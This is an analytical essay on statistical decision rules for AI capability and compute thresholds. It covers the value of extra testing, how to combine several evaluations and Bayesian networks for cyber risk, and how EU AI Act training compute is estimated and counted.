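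Under the precautionary principle, a developer withholds a model until it can show that the model won't cause a catastrophe, whatever the consequences of delay. This makes most sense when the catastrophe would be irreversible, such as extinction, because the developer can still release the model later. Critics reply that delay can do irreversible harm too, for example to patients who die before a model helps find a treatment. If both choices might lead to an unlimited loss, the principle rules out both. It also gives a far-fetched story about catastrophe as much weight as a well-supported one, since any nonzero probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite.

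The critics are right that an unlimited loss cannot guide a decision, but not every catastrophe has to go into an ordinary cost calculation. The UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In such schemes, Koessler and colleagues explain, risks between the limits must usually be reduced until the cost of reducing them further would be "grossly disproportionate". An AI policy could set similar limits for catastrophes with a plausible pathway. A model would always fail if the probability of catastrophe were above one limit and pass if it were below a second, much lower one. Between the two, the developer would have to add safeguards or gather more evidence.

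### What another batch of tasks is worth

The *expected value of sample information* is the expected loss from the best decision available now, minus the expected loss if the testers gather more evidence before deciding. It is the value of the extra evidence before subtracting the cost of collecting it.

Suppose the testers can give the invented model a second batch of 100 new tasks. They keep the flat prior and the loss ratio of 20 to 1, and measure everything in units of the loss from a false fail. At present the model fails, with an expected loss of 0.93.

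If the model solves k tasks in the second batch, the distribution for its true rate becomes Beta(15 + k, 187 − k). With 16 more successes, the probability of being over the threshold is 4.0%, so the model passes. With 17 it is 5.9%, so the model still fails. The chance of each possible k, given the first batch, is

P(k) = C(100, k) × B(15 + k, 187 − k) / B(15, 87)

where B is the beta function. Adding this up from 0 to 16 gives a 66% chance that the second batch would earn the model a pass. The four possible outcomes are as follows.

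| Outcome after the second batch | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, model below the threshold | 65.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Pass, model over the threshold | 0.8% | 20 | 0.16 |
| Fail, model below the threshold | 27.1% | 1 | 0.27 |
| Fail, model over the threshold | 6.6% | 0 | 0 |

The expected loss falls from 0.93 to 0.43, so the second batch is worth about 0.5 units. If a false fail costs $1 million, the testers should be willing to pay up to about $500,000 for the batch. It would cost around $1,000 at the $10 per attempt that AISI reported for its cyber tasks. A perfect test would be worth 0.93 units, so the second batch provides more than half of the possible benefit.

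The value depends heavily on the first score.

| First score out of 100 | Verdict now | Chance that a second batch changes it | Value of the second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pass | Under 0.1% | Under 0.001 |
| 10 | Pass | 2% | 0.04 |
| 13 | Pass | 21% | 0.54 |
| 14 | Fail | 66% | 0.50 |
| 17 | Fail | 23% | 0.13 |
| 20 | Fail | 3% | 0.01 |

Further testing is most valuable near the cut-off, where new evidence is most likely to change the decision. It is slightly more valuable after a result of 13, which passes, than after 14, which fails. The verdict is much less likely to change at 13, but testing there can prevent a false pass. Developers have less reason to request more testing after a pass, since it can only take the pass away. A policy should therefore require a second batch on both sides of the cut-off.

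Allowing a second batch also changes the test's error rates. A model exactly at the threshold has a 4.7% chance of scoring 13 or lower on the first batch. If the developer can run a second batch whenever the model fails the first, and the model passes with a combined score of 30 or lower out of 200, the chance of a false pass rises to 7.3%. Lowering the first limit to 11 and leaving the combined limit at 30 would keep that chance below 5%, at 4.9%.

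Factories face the same choice when they consider buying better instruments. In one example from OIML, a measuring system five times as precise would cut false passes from about 0.1% of items to 0.04%, and false fails from 1.5% to 0.07%. If a false pass counts as 20 units of loss and a false fail as 1, the expected loss per 100,000 items would fall from 3,500 units to 870. A factory can spread the cost of the instrument over all those items, whereas an AI developer may have to pay for a new test to judge a single model.

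### When more trials cannot help

The value of 0.5 units assumes that the test is unbiased. Suppose instead that the invented model is the earlier one, which has a true rate of 22% but averages only 16% without tools. It scores 14 and correctly fails. A second batch without tools would produce a false pass, with 16 or fewer successes, about 57% of the time. Following the calculation would therefore have meant running a test that was more likely than not to replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

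Doubts about the test's validity can also make a pass impossible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test completely failed to bring out the capability, and that in this case the model is equally likely to be over or under the threshold. That alone puts the probability of being over at 5%, which is above the 4.8% cut-off. More low scores would not help, because a faulty test would produce them too. The testers would have to check the test itself, for example by running it on a model already known to have the capability.

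Such doubts are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to assess. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Even a valid test may need too many trials if the dangerous behaviour is rare. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers a given harm rate and half that rate equally likely. If the higher rate is 1%, the regulator needs 915 harmless responses in a row before release. This rises to 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014% and the budget is 100,000 prompts, even harmless responses to every prompt would not double the odds that the model has the lower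 rate. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence in such cases instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

### The cost of harder tests

Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's tasks, so few were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, but the upper confidence limit was about 60 hours. If a policy's threshold had been 40 hours, this result could not have shown with 95% confidence that the model was below it. Running the same tasks again would not have helped much, because METR needed results from longer tasks.

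Longer tasks are expensive to create. Testers place a task on a scale of human working time by timing people who complete it, and these times are called *human baselines*. Two baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. At $300 an hour, that is $960,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If a false fail would cost $1 million, a test worth 0.5 units would not justify this expense. It could if a false fail would cost $50 million or if the test served several models.

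The work also takes time. If the developer holds the model back while specialists complete the tasks, the test causes some of the delay it was supposed to avoid. If the developer releases the model first, the public bears the risk in the meantime. A new benchmark may also become too easy before it is finished. At the current rate of progress, it is plausible that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. New tasks or trials with human participants could still provide evidence. But the trials can take months, so a developer that waits until a model is ready before designing one will probably get the results too late.

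### Failures as bias or lag

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when testing falls behind. It places danger on a single scale and estimates a model's danger as the highest level any test detects. It assumes tests never detect a danger that isn't there, so any error makes the estimate too low. Testing can then fail through *bias*, the gap between the estimated and true levels, or *lag*, the delay between a model crossing a threshold and a test detecting it.

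Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where there are more or better tests. If the rate is r, the chance of missing a crossing is

probability of missing it = exp(−r × distance above the threshold)

When the rate varies, the exponent is the sum of the contributions from each part of the scale. In the main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by 1 at each time step.

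| Detection rate | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10 | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.27 steps |

The last row has a shorter average lag than the second, even though its tests are worse, because the average excludes undetected crossings. An evaluator that reported only its average lag could therefore appear to improve when it was missing more crossings.

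In the model, if evaluators spend their budget only on dangers close to the current estimate, the bias grows because the tests keep falling behind. If they spend it only on a distant threshold, they may not see capability rising towards it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They also find that the longer evaluators wait to build good tests, the more they must spend in a short time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger. The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues did not attempt a full case study because detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. The model also leaves out false fails, so evaluators can't use it to work out when extra testing stops being worthwhile.

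A safety buffer has to cover capability gains between assessments, any understatement by the tests, and chance. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next risk assessment. The company may test more often if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate, but the framework does not define the buffer. In the invented test, suppose success rates rise by 4 points between assessments and the tests understate them by up to 5. The alert threshold would then have to be 9 points below the critical level, at 11%, before any allowance for chance. If the company waited twice as long between assessments, the threshold would have to be 7%.

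## Combining several evaluations into one verdict

The invented policy relies on a single set of tasks, but real thresholds usually rest on several kinds of evidence: question sets, tasks the model carries out as an agent, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and trials that compare people with and without access to it. The results often conflict, so a policy needs rules for combining them as well as for judging each one.

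### Why one test is rarely enough

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common types of assessment. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. This is quick and cheap, but the scores often relate only indirectly to real attacks. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts think limits attackers, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The experts may have picked the wrong ability, and an attacker could combine two models that each lack something the other has. In a threat simulation, people or models carry out a large part of an attack using safe substitutes. This provides the most direct evidence, but it costs the most, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

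Developers often run evaluations in sequence, moving to a more demanding one only if the cheaper one cannot clear the model. This saves money, but a model over the threshold can be wrongly cleared at any stage. If three stages each catch 80% of such models, and their errors are independent, the sequence catches only 0.8³, or 51%. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately send too many models on for further assessment, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running another test. If the first two stages were cautious enough to catch 98% each, the sequence would catch 77%.

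### Any test, or all of them

A test *trips* when its result indicates that the model has reached the threshold. Suppose a policy uses five tests whose errors are independent, and each test trips for 5% of models below the threshold and 80% of models over it.

Suppose a model takes five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of flagging a model below the threshold and a 20% chance of missing one above it. If one flag is enough to fail the model, the probability of a false fail is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and the probability of a false pass is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If all five tests must flag the model, false fails almost disappear, but the probability of a false pass rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Requiring at least two flags gives 2.3% false fails and 0.7% false passes.

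Whether two trips out of five tests should be enough to fail a model depends on what the tests measure. If all five measure the same capability, a single trip may well be chance. If each covers a different route to the same harm, a model that can follow only one route should trip only one test, and the two-trip rule would usually clear it. If each covers a step that an attacker can't skip, the model is dangerous only when it can do all five steps.

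Many threats combine these cases. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* treats a model as posing a risk if it meets every requirement in at least one of several sets of minimum capabilities. For autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, skill at writing deceptive emails is irrelevant by itself, but it matters much more if the model can also exploit software flaws and move from one machine to another.

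The error rates of the individual tests should reflect this structure. If a route needs three capabilities and each test detects 80% of models that have the capability it measures, the policy will detect only 51% of models that can follow the route. To detect 95%, each test has to detect about 98%. If a model can fail on any one of five tests, keeping the overall false-fail rate at 5% means each test can have a false-fail rate of only 1%. If scores follow a normal distribution, that stricter standard reduces each test's detection rate from 80% to 57%. A model that should fail all five tests would still rarely pass them all, but a model that can follow only one route would do so about 40% of the time.

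A policy can easily leave this choice open, as a proposal published by the EU's Joint Research Centre shows. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a "dual-trigger" framework for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The triggers are high general capability and a harmful tendency found on safety benchmarks, such as a willingness to answer dangerous requests. The paper is an external study and does not represent the European Commission's position.

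The study is unclear about whether one trigger is enough. Vanschoren argues that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable, which suggests that either trigger should count. But the study also recommends tiered testing to save money. A model below a minimum capability level would generally skip the detailed safety tests unless it raised warnings about manipulation or loss of control or was meant for a high-risk use, which is closer to requiring both triggers. With the error rates above, an either-trigger rule would wrongly trip 10% of the time and miss 4% of the models it should catch, compared with 0.25% and 36% for a rule that requires both.

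Requiring both a high capability score and a poor safety score would be a particularly bad rule for deciding that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer could stay under the threshold by training a highly capable model to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker might then remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. A good safety score may be evidence that safeguards work, but it should not be used to dismiss evidence of capability.

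### Tests that make the same mistakes

Five tests of one model are unlikely to have independent errors, because the same team often runs them with the same software, token budget and prompts. The next table uses normally distributed scores to compare independent errors with errors correlated at 0.5.

| Model fails if | False fail, independent | False fail, correlated | False pass, independent | False pass, correlated |
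|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test trips | 23% | 17% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| At least two trip | 2.3% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| All five trip | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 67% | 49% |

Correlation lowers the higher error rate of each extreme rule and raises the lower one. With perfect correlation, all three rules would have the same error rates as a single test, 5% false fails and 20% false passes. The change in the first row should worry regulators most, because the probability of a false pass rises about 75-fold. The two-trip rule also becomes much less appealing, since both of its error rates are now above 5%.

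Shared under-elicitation can weaken the evidence from repeated passes more than these figures suggest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers' common setup hides the capability completely, so that a model over the threshold passes each test as often as one below it. Five passes would then be only about 10 times as likely for a model below the threshold as for one over it, compared with about 2,400 times if there were no such risk. More tests with the same setup cannot raise this ratio above 10.

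If five teams instead built separate setups, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, five passes would again be strong evidence, by a factor of about 490. Real teams would share some blind spots, so the actual factor would be lower. Still, adding a second team with its own tools would usually improve a policy more than adding a sixth test by the first team.

### One model, several limits

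So far, the five tests have contributed to one verdict on one threshold. A developer may also have to show that a model is below five thresholds, such as those for biology, chemistry, hacking, manipulation and automated research. Chemists have the same problem with medicines and alloys, which must meet a limit for each of several components.

The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the *particular risk* of a wrong decision about one component from the *total risk* of a wrong decision about the whole item. The total risk can be significant even when every component has passed its own assessment. In *Conformity assessment of multicomponent materials or objects*, an earlier case study of denatured alcohol, Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2017) calculated the total risk by combining the particular risks.

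Suppose a model has passed all five tests, and each result leaves a 5% probability that it is over that threshold anyway. If these possibilities are independent, the model has a 23% probability of being over at least one threshold. The total would be 5% if the model had to be over all the thresholds or none, and 25% if it could never be over more than one. For the total to be 5% with independent possibilities, each would need a probability of about 1%.

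A developer that looks only at each test's error rate could miss this. Under guarded acceptance at 5%, it could truthfully report that each test has at most a 5% probability of a false pass, while its board approves a model with a 23% probability of exceeding at least one threshold.

The total risk can range from 5% to 25%, depending on how the quantities vary together. A second *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (Pennecchi, Kuselman and Hibbert, 2023) covers materials whose components must add up to 100%, so that more of one means less of the others. AI capabilities have no such constraint and often improve together, which would tend to bring the total risk below the figure for independent quantities. Testers need evidence of how strongly the capabilities vary together before they use a lower figure.

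### Reducing the results to one number

A weighted score replaces the five verdicts with an average. This works well for tests of the same capability, where a low result on one and a high result on another may both be due to chance. It works much less well for tests of separate routes to harm. A model that solves 55% of exploit-writing tasks and 10% of the tasks on each of four other tests has an equally weighted average of 19%. The model would fall below a 20% threshold even if its exploit writing alone made it dangerous.

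Averaging can also hide a conflict between tests. Suppose two tests meant to measure the same success rate give 10% and 22%, each with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. The usual formula gives an average of 16% with an expanded uncertainty of 2.8 points, which puts the whole interval below 20%. But the 12-point gap is over four times the standard uncertainty of the difference, so at least one of the tests is probably measuring something else or has an unrecognised error.

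*Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in semiconductor manufacturing, calls unexplained disagreement of this kind *dark uncertainty*. It recommends checking for dark uncertainty before combining results, then reviewing how each uncertainty was estimated. If the disagreement remains, analysts should use a *random effects model*, which adds the unexplained variation to the uncertainty. Here that would raise the expanded uncertainty to about 12 points, so the range would run from 4% to 28% and include the threshold. Two results are too few to estimate the extra variation well, but the wider range reflects their disagreement much better. The paper also cautions that results may agree even when they come from measurements of different quantities.

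A more elaborate approach treats every test as an imperfect measure of one underlying, or *latent*, capability. Statisticians can then estimate that capability from tests of different difficulty, much as an examiner can compare pupils who answered different questions. This works well if scores on the tests rise and fall together. A model with an unusual mix of abilities, such as one that is excellent at hacking but poor at biology, will not fit a single scale. If all the tests under-elicit the model's capability, the estimate will be lower but will look just as certain.

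Irregular uses a simpler scale within each type of capability. Testers group tasks by difficulty, plot the success rate at each level and find the difficulty at which it falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. Suppose a model succeeds 95%, 70%, 30%, 8% and 0% of the time at levels 1 to 5. Drawing straight lines between the points gives a capability level of about 3.9 at a 10% success rate, but only 2.5 at 50%. The lower rate makes more sense when an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success.

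The resulting level is easy to compare with a threat model, but it can look more definite than it is. A model with a true success rate of 8% at level 4 would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least twice in 20 attempts, which would put its measured curve at level 4 or higher. Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times. A policy would also need a reported range for the level and a decision rule to apply to it, as with any other score.

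### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Some test results are stronger evidence than others, and counting how many tests were tripped ignores this difference. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the model is over the threshold divided by its probability if the model is below. By Bayes' theorem, testers can multiply their starting odds by each result's likelihood ratio to get the updated odds that the model is over the threshold, provided the results are independent given which side of the threshold the model is on.

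Suppose the testers initially think there is a 30% probability that a model is over the threshold, which is odds of 3 to 7.

| Result | Probability if over | Probability if below | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set trips | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Agent tasks do not trip | 30% | 90% | 1/3 |
| Expert red team does not trip | 20% | 80% | 1/4 |

The three ratios multiply to 1/6, which lowers the odds that the model is over the threshold to 1 to 14, a probability of 6.7%. The question set flagged the model, but it also flags nearly half of all harmless models, so the other two results outweigh it. An any-test rule would have failed the model on the question set alone. The model also narrowly fails at the 4.8% cut-off for a loss ratio of 20 to 1, but that verdict is better justified because it takes all three results into account.

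Now suppose the developer adds a second set of agent tasks, built from the same templates as the first, and the model doesn't trigger that one either. Because the two sets provide much of the same evidence, the testers need to know how likely the second result was given the first. Suppose that, among models that didn't trigger the first set, 80% of those over the threshold and 95% of those below it would also not trigger the second. The new ratio is then 0.84, so the probability falls to 5.7% and the model still fails. Multiplying by another 1/3 instead would count the shared evidence twice, which would cut the probability to 2.3% and let the model pass.

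Evaluations can also overlap in less obvious ways. An expert who reads the benchmark scores before giving an opinion is partly repeating them, and a red team that chooses its attacks after seeing what failed in the agent tasks is partly repeating those tasks. Testers should collect expert opinions and red-team findings before sharing the other results, or treat them as interpretations of those results rather than additional evidence.

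### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

A *Bayesian network* represents how several results depend on each other. It is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain variables, each with possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. Each node has a table giving the probability of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. When someone enters a new result, software updates the probabilities throughout the network. The earlier calculation about a faulty setup can be drawn as a small network in which one node represents whether the model is over the threshold, another whether the setup works, and arrows run from both to all five tests.

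Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks because they think no single benchmark can show that a model has crossed an intolerable risk threshold. Their sample threshold covers AI that changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or that rapidly or dramatically shifts the threat landscape. They break this threshold into elements, and the elements into variables whose states can be assigned probabilities. They then connect the variables with arrows, fill in the probabilities and check the network against known attack patterns, expert opinion and new incidents.

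The case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. Benchmarks and red-teaming can provide data on how convincing a model's messages are and how easily users can get around its refusals. Threat reports and historical records can provide the volume of attacks, and other tests can measure the accuracy of email filters.

Researchers have to use judgement to choose the variables and their states, and experts may have to supply many of the arrows and probabilities. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's estimate by the expert's confidence, much as the earlier priors counted as 20 or 100 trials. A very confident expert can therefore outweigh the data. Suppose an expert puts an attack's success rate at 30%, and 8 of 80 observed attacks succeeded. The combined estimate is 14% if the expert's opinion counts as 20 observations and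 24% if it counts as 200.

The case study produces a list of variables and an illustrative diagram. The diagram links factors such as technical email filtering and the AI's command of language to whether an employee opens a malicious email. That outcome is several steps away from the sample threshold, and the paper does not report a probability that any model has crossed it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method yet for converting evaluation results into probabilities.

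A much smaller calculation shows the difficulty. The paper cites a study in which people clicked on 54% of fully automated phishing messages, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. Suppose that an attacker's AI writes at the higher standard 70% of the time and that filters let through 20% of all messages. The probability that a message leads to a click is then

0.2 × (0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.12) ≈ 8.3%

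The 54% and 12% come from an experiment, but the 70% and 20% are invented. If the filters let through 10%, the answer halves. The network makes this dependence easy to see, but it doesn't replace the missing measurement.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes further and puts numbers into networks for nine types of attack. The researchers estimated the risk without AI from historical data, case studies and expert review. To estimate what AI adds, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how the risk in one scenario would change as models solved harder benchmark tasks. The experts discussed their initial estimates and then revised them. To scale this up, the researchers also used a language model to play five different experts.

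Murray and colleagues took some care to avoid double counting. For example, they sometimes left out evading defences as a separate step because the success rates of other steps already included it. But they linked nearly all the AI estimates to just two benchmarks, neither of which covers deceiving people. A misleading result on one benchmark can therefore distort several parts of the network at once. The networks' estimates of total risk were higher with current AI in seven of the nine scenarios, but the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

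### Formal rules and expert panels

Instead of using a formula, a panel of experts can read all the results and reach a verdict together. The panel can notice that a test was broken, that a model succeeded in a way nobody anticipated, or that two reassuring results came from the same faulty setup. Few formulas would account for these cases unless their designers had thought of them.

A panel also has to make assumptions about error rates and overlap, but its members may never state them. Two panels could reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and an outsider would have trouble finding out why. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers, even very uncertain ones, lets experts identify exactly where they disagree. The experts in their study varied widely in how confident they were in judging their own uncertainty, so it would be a mistake to add up their opinions as if they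 were equally reliable.

People may forget that some inputs to a formal calculation are judgements. A network that gives a 4.7% probability of crossing a threshold appears to satisfy a 5% limit, but slightly changing one guessed input might raise the probability to 9%. Developers should therefore report the result over the plausible range of each judgement, as with the choice of prior. If the verdict changes within any of these ranges, the calculation does not justify a pass.

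For most thresholds today, too little is known about tests' error rates to base the verdict on a network. A simple rule matched to the threat model is easier to check. Any one test can trip the rule if the tests cover separate routes to harm, but all of them must do so if they cover steps that can't be avoided. A panel could then be allowed to change a pass to a fail if it finds a weakness the tests share. To change a fail to a pass, it should have to identify a specific fault and get the developer to repeat the affected test.

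## Estimating training compute near a legal threshold

A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, so it should be easier to tell whether a model has crossed a compute threshold than a capability threshold. Close to the compute threshold there is still plenty of doubt, and much of it comes from the rules about what to count.

### What crossing the line triggers

The EU's AI Act sets its training compute threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set theirs at 10^26. Amendments to the EU's Act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists no change to the compute threshold.

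The EU presumes that a model above its training compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to do this. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

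The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove this without relying on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The obligations apply until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the argument. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Developers must first estimate their compute before the main training run starts, when some of the numbers they need are still forecasts.

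### Two ways to estimate compute

The annex to the guidelines describes two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. (U is utilisation here, not expanded uncertainty.) Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

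Suppose a developer plans to run 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 40 days at 35% utilisation. The guidelines list the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second, so the estimated training compute is about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the legal threshold.

When independent quantities are multiplied, the squares of their relative standard uncertainties add up:

(u_C/C)² = (u_N/N)² + (u_L/L)² + (u_H/H)² + (u_U/U)²

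The table applies this to the example. The uncertainties are invented but plausible for a run that has not started.

| Input | Planned value | Relative standard uncertainty | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (N) | 8,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Duration (L) | 40 days | 3% | 4% |
| Peak speed (H) | 989 trillion per second | 2% | 2% |
| Utilisation (U) | 35%, give or take 5 points | 14% | 94% |

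The combined standard uncertainty is about 15%, and nearly all of it comes from utilisation rather than the other three inputs. Halving the uncertainty in utilisation would cut the combined uncertainty to 8%. The current 95% range is about 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.24 × 10^25, and the run has a 38% probability of crossing the legal threshold.

A developer can make a larger error by looking up the wrong peak speed. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count every operation the same at any precision. A developer that trains in 8-bit but multiplies its 8-bit utilisation figure by the 16-bit peak speed would report about half the true total.

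The architecture-based method counts operations from the design of the model. For large *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and four more when training works backwards through the model to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would need 9.6 × 10^24 operations, the same as the hardware example.

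Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked this shortcut on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10^25, while a detailed count that included the extra computation for long texts gave 4.06 × 10^25. They reasonably call this discrepancy small, but the same proportional correction would raise the estimate for the 100-billion-parameter model to about 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold.

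The shortcut needs more care with *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates its compute twentyfold. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters.

They also recommend that developers report both estimates so that regulators can compare them. This is a weaker check than it appears if the developer calculates utilisation in the usual way, by dividing the number of tokens processed per second by the number the chips could process at peak speed. That peak number is calculated from the operations needed per token, about 6P. Substituting this utilisation into the hardware formula cancels N and H and leaves 6PD, so the two estimates would agree even if the token count were wrong. For an independent check, utilisation has to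 come from measurements of the chips themselves.

### The 30% margin

Paragraph 123 of the guidelines lets a developer use any method as long as the estimate is, in the developer's "best judgement", accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must document its assumptions and the uncertainties. The European Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example before training is complete.

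If R is the reported estimate, the true value can be anywhere from 0.7R to 1.3R. The range includes 10^25 whenever

10^25 / 1.3 ≤ R ≤ 10^25 / 0.7

which is from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25. Any estimate in this zone is compatible with a true value on either side of the line.

The guidelines have no separate notification rule for the zone. A developer whose estimate meets the threshold must notify the Commission, and one whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring its compute. This is simple acceptance with a cap on uncertainty, like the rule for shop scales described earlier, except that the cap is loose and rests on the developer's judgement. The guidelines also don't say how often an estimate may miss by more than 30%. Suppose a run will use 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the developer's estimate is unbiased. If 30% is the expanded uncertainty, the estimate will fall below the threshold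 about 13% of the time. If it is the standard uncertainty, that rises to 29%.

Another sentence in the guidelines could support a stricter reading, because notification may be required before training ends if the developer can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". The example run has a 38% chance of crossing, so the developer can wait if "reasonably likely" means more likely than not. If a one-in-five chance is enough, a developer with a standard uncertainty of 15% should notify from an estimate of about 8.9 × 10^24. The steps that follow in the guidelines compare the estimate alone with the threshold, so most developers will probably use the first reading.

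Developers with estimates just below the threshold benefit most from this. A run that uses 1.29 × 10^25 operations could have a reported estimate of 9.95 × 10^24 and still be within the margin. In effect, the threshold could rise by 30%, much as conformity factors raised the emissions limit for diesel cars. A developer that knew the higher figure and reported the lower one could hardly claim that the lower figure was its best judgement, but it could honestly get a similar result by choosing an estimation method that gives a lower figure.

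Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose the two methods give 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 for the same run. Only the second estimate would require notification. The study proposes using the geometric mean in such cases, which is 1.006 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Its annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is 9.92 × 10^24, just under. The inconsistency looks like a slip and would make no difference for most models, but a rule for borderline cases has to specify which average to use.

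The Commission could fix most of this with little effort by asking developers for a provisional notice whenever 1.3 times the planned estimate is over 10^25, with no further duties until they have better figures. After training, the developer has records of the run, so the margin could shrink to perhaps 10%. The guidelines currently allow 30% at both stages, although their main example of why developers need this margin concerns estimates made before training is complete. They also call for the notified figure to two significant digits, but the second digit means little when the estimate may be off by 30%.

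### What counts as training compute

Measurement error often affects the estimate less than the counting rules do. The guidelines say developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Developers do not have to count compute used for evaluations or for failed experiments that contributed only to the researchers' knowledge.

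A developer must count the compute used to generate *synthetic data*, which is data written by AI models, unless the public can access that data. The count includes compute used for samples that the developer threw away.

Suppose a developer uses 8.0 × 10^24 operations to train a model, including training it on synthetic text. To produce that text, a second model, with 400 billion parameters, generated 5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 5 trillion took about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 4.0 × 10^24 operations.

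| Counting rule | Total | Side of the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's rule, data kept private | 1.20 × 10^25 | Over |
| Count only the samples kept | 8.4 × 10^24 | Under |
| Commission's rule, data published | 8.0 × 10^24 | Under |
| Erben and colleagues' rule | 8.0 × 10^24 | Under |

The developer could therefore move the model across the threshold by publishing a dataset, without changing any of the model's parameters. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text a developer found on the internet, but a developer that generated the data itself knows how much compute that took.

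Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, whether or not the data is public, because other developers could also train on it and that compute is hard to trace. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the AI Act, whose recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Their proposal would also let developers omit minor operations from detailed tracking if these total less than 20% of the compute. For a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving out 19% would give 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25.

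The rule can also require figures that a developer doesn't have. A developer that buys private synthetic data, or generates it through another company's API, may not know how large the model that produced the data was or how many samples the supplier discarded.

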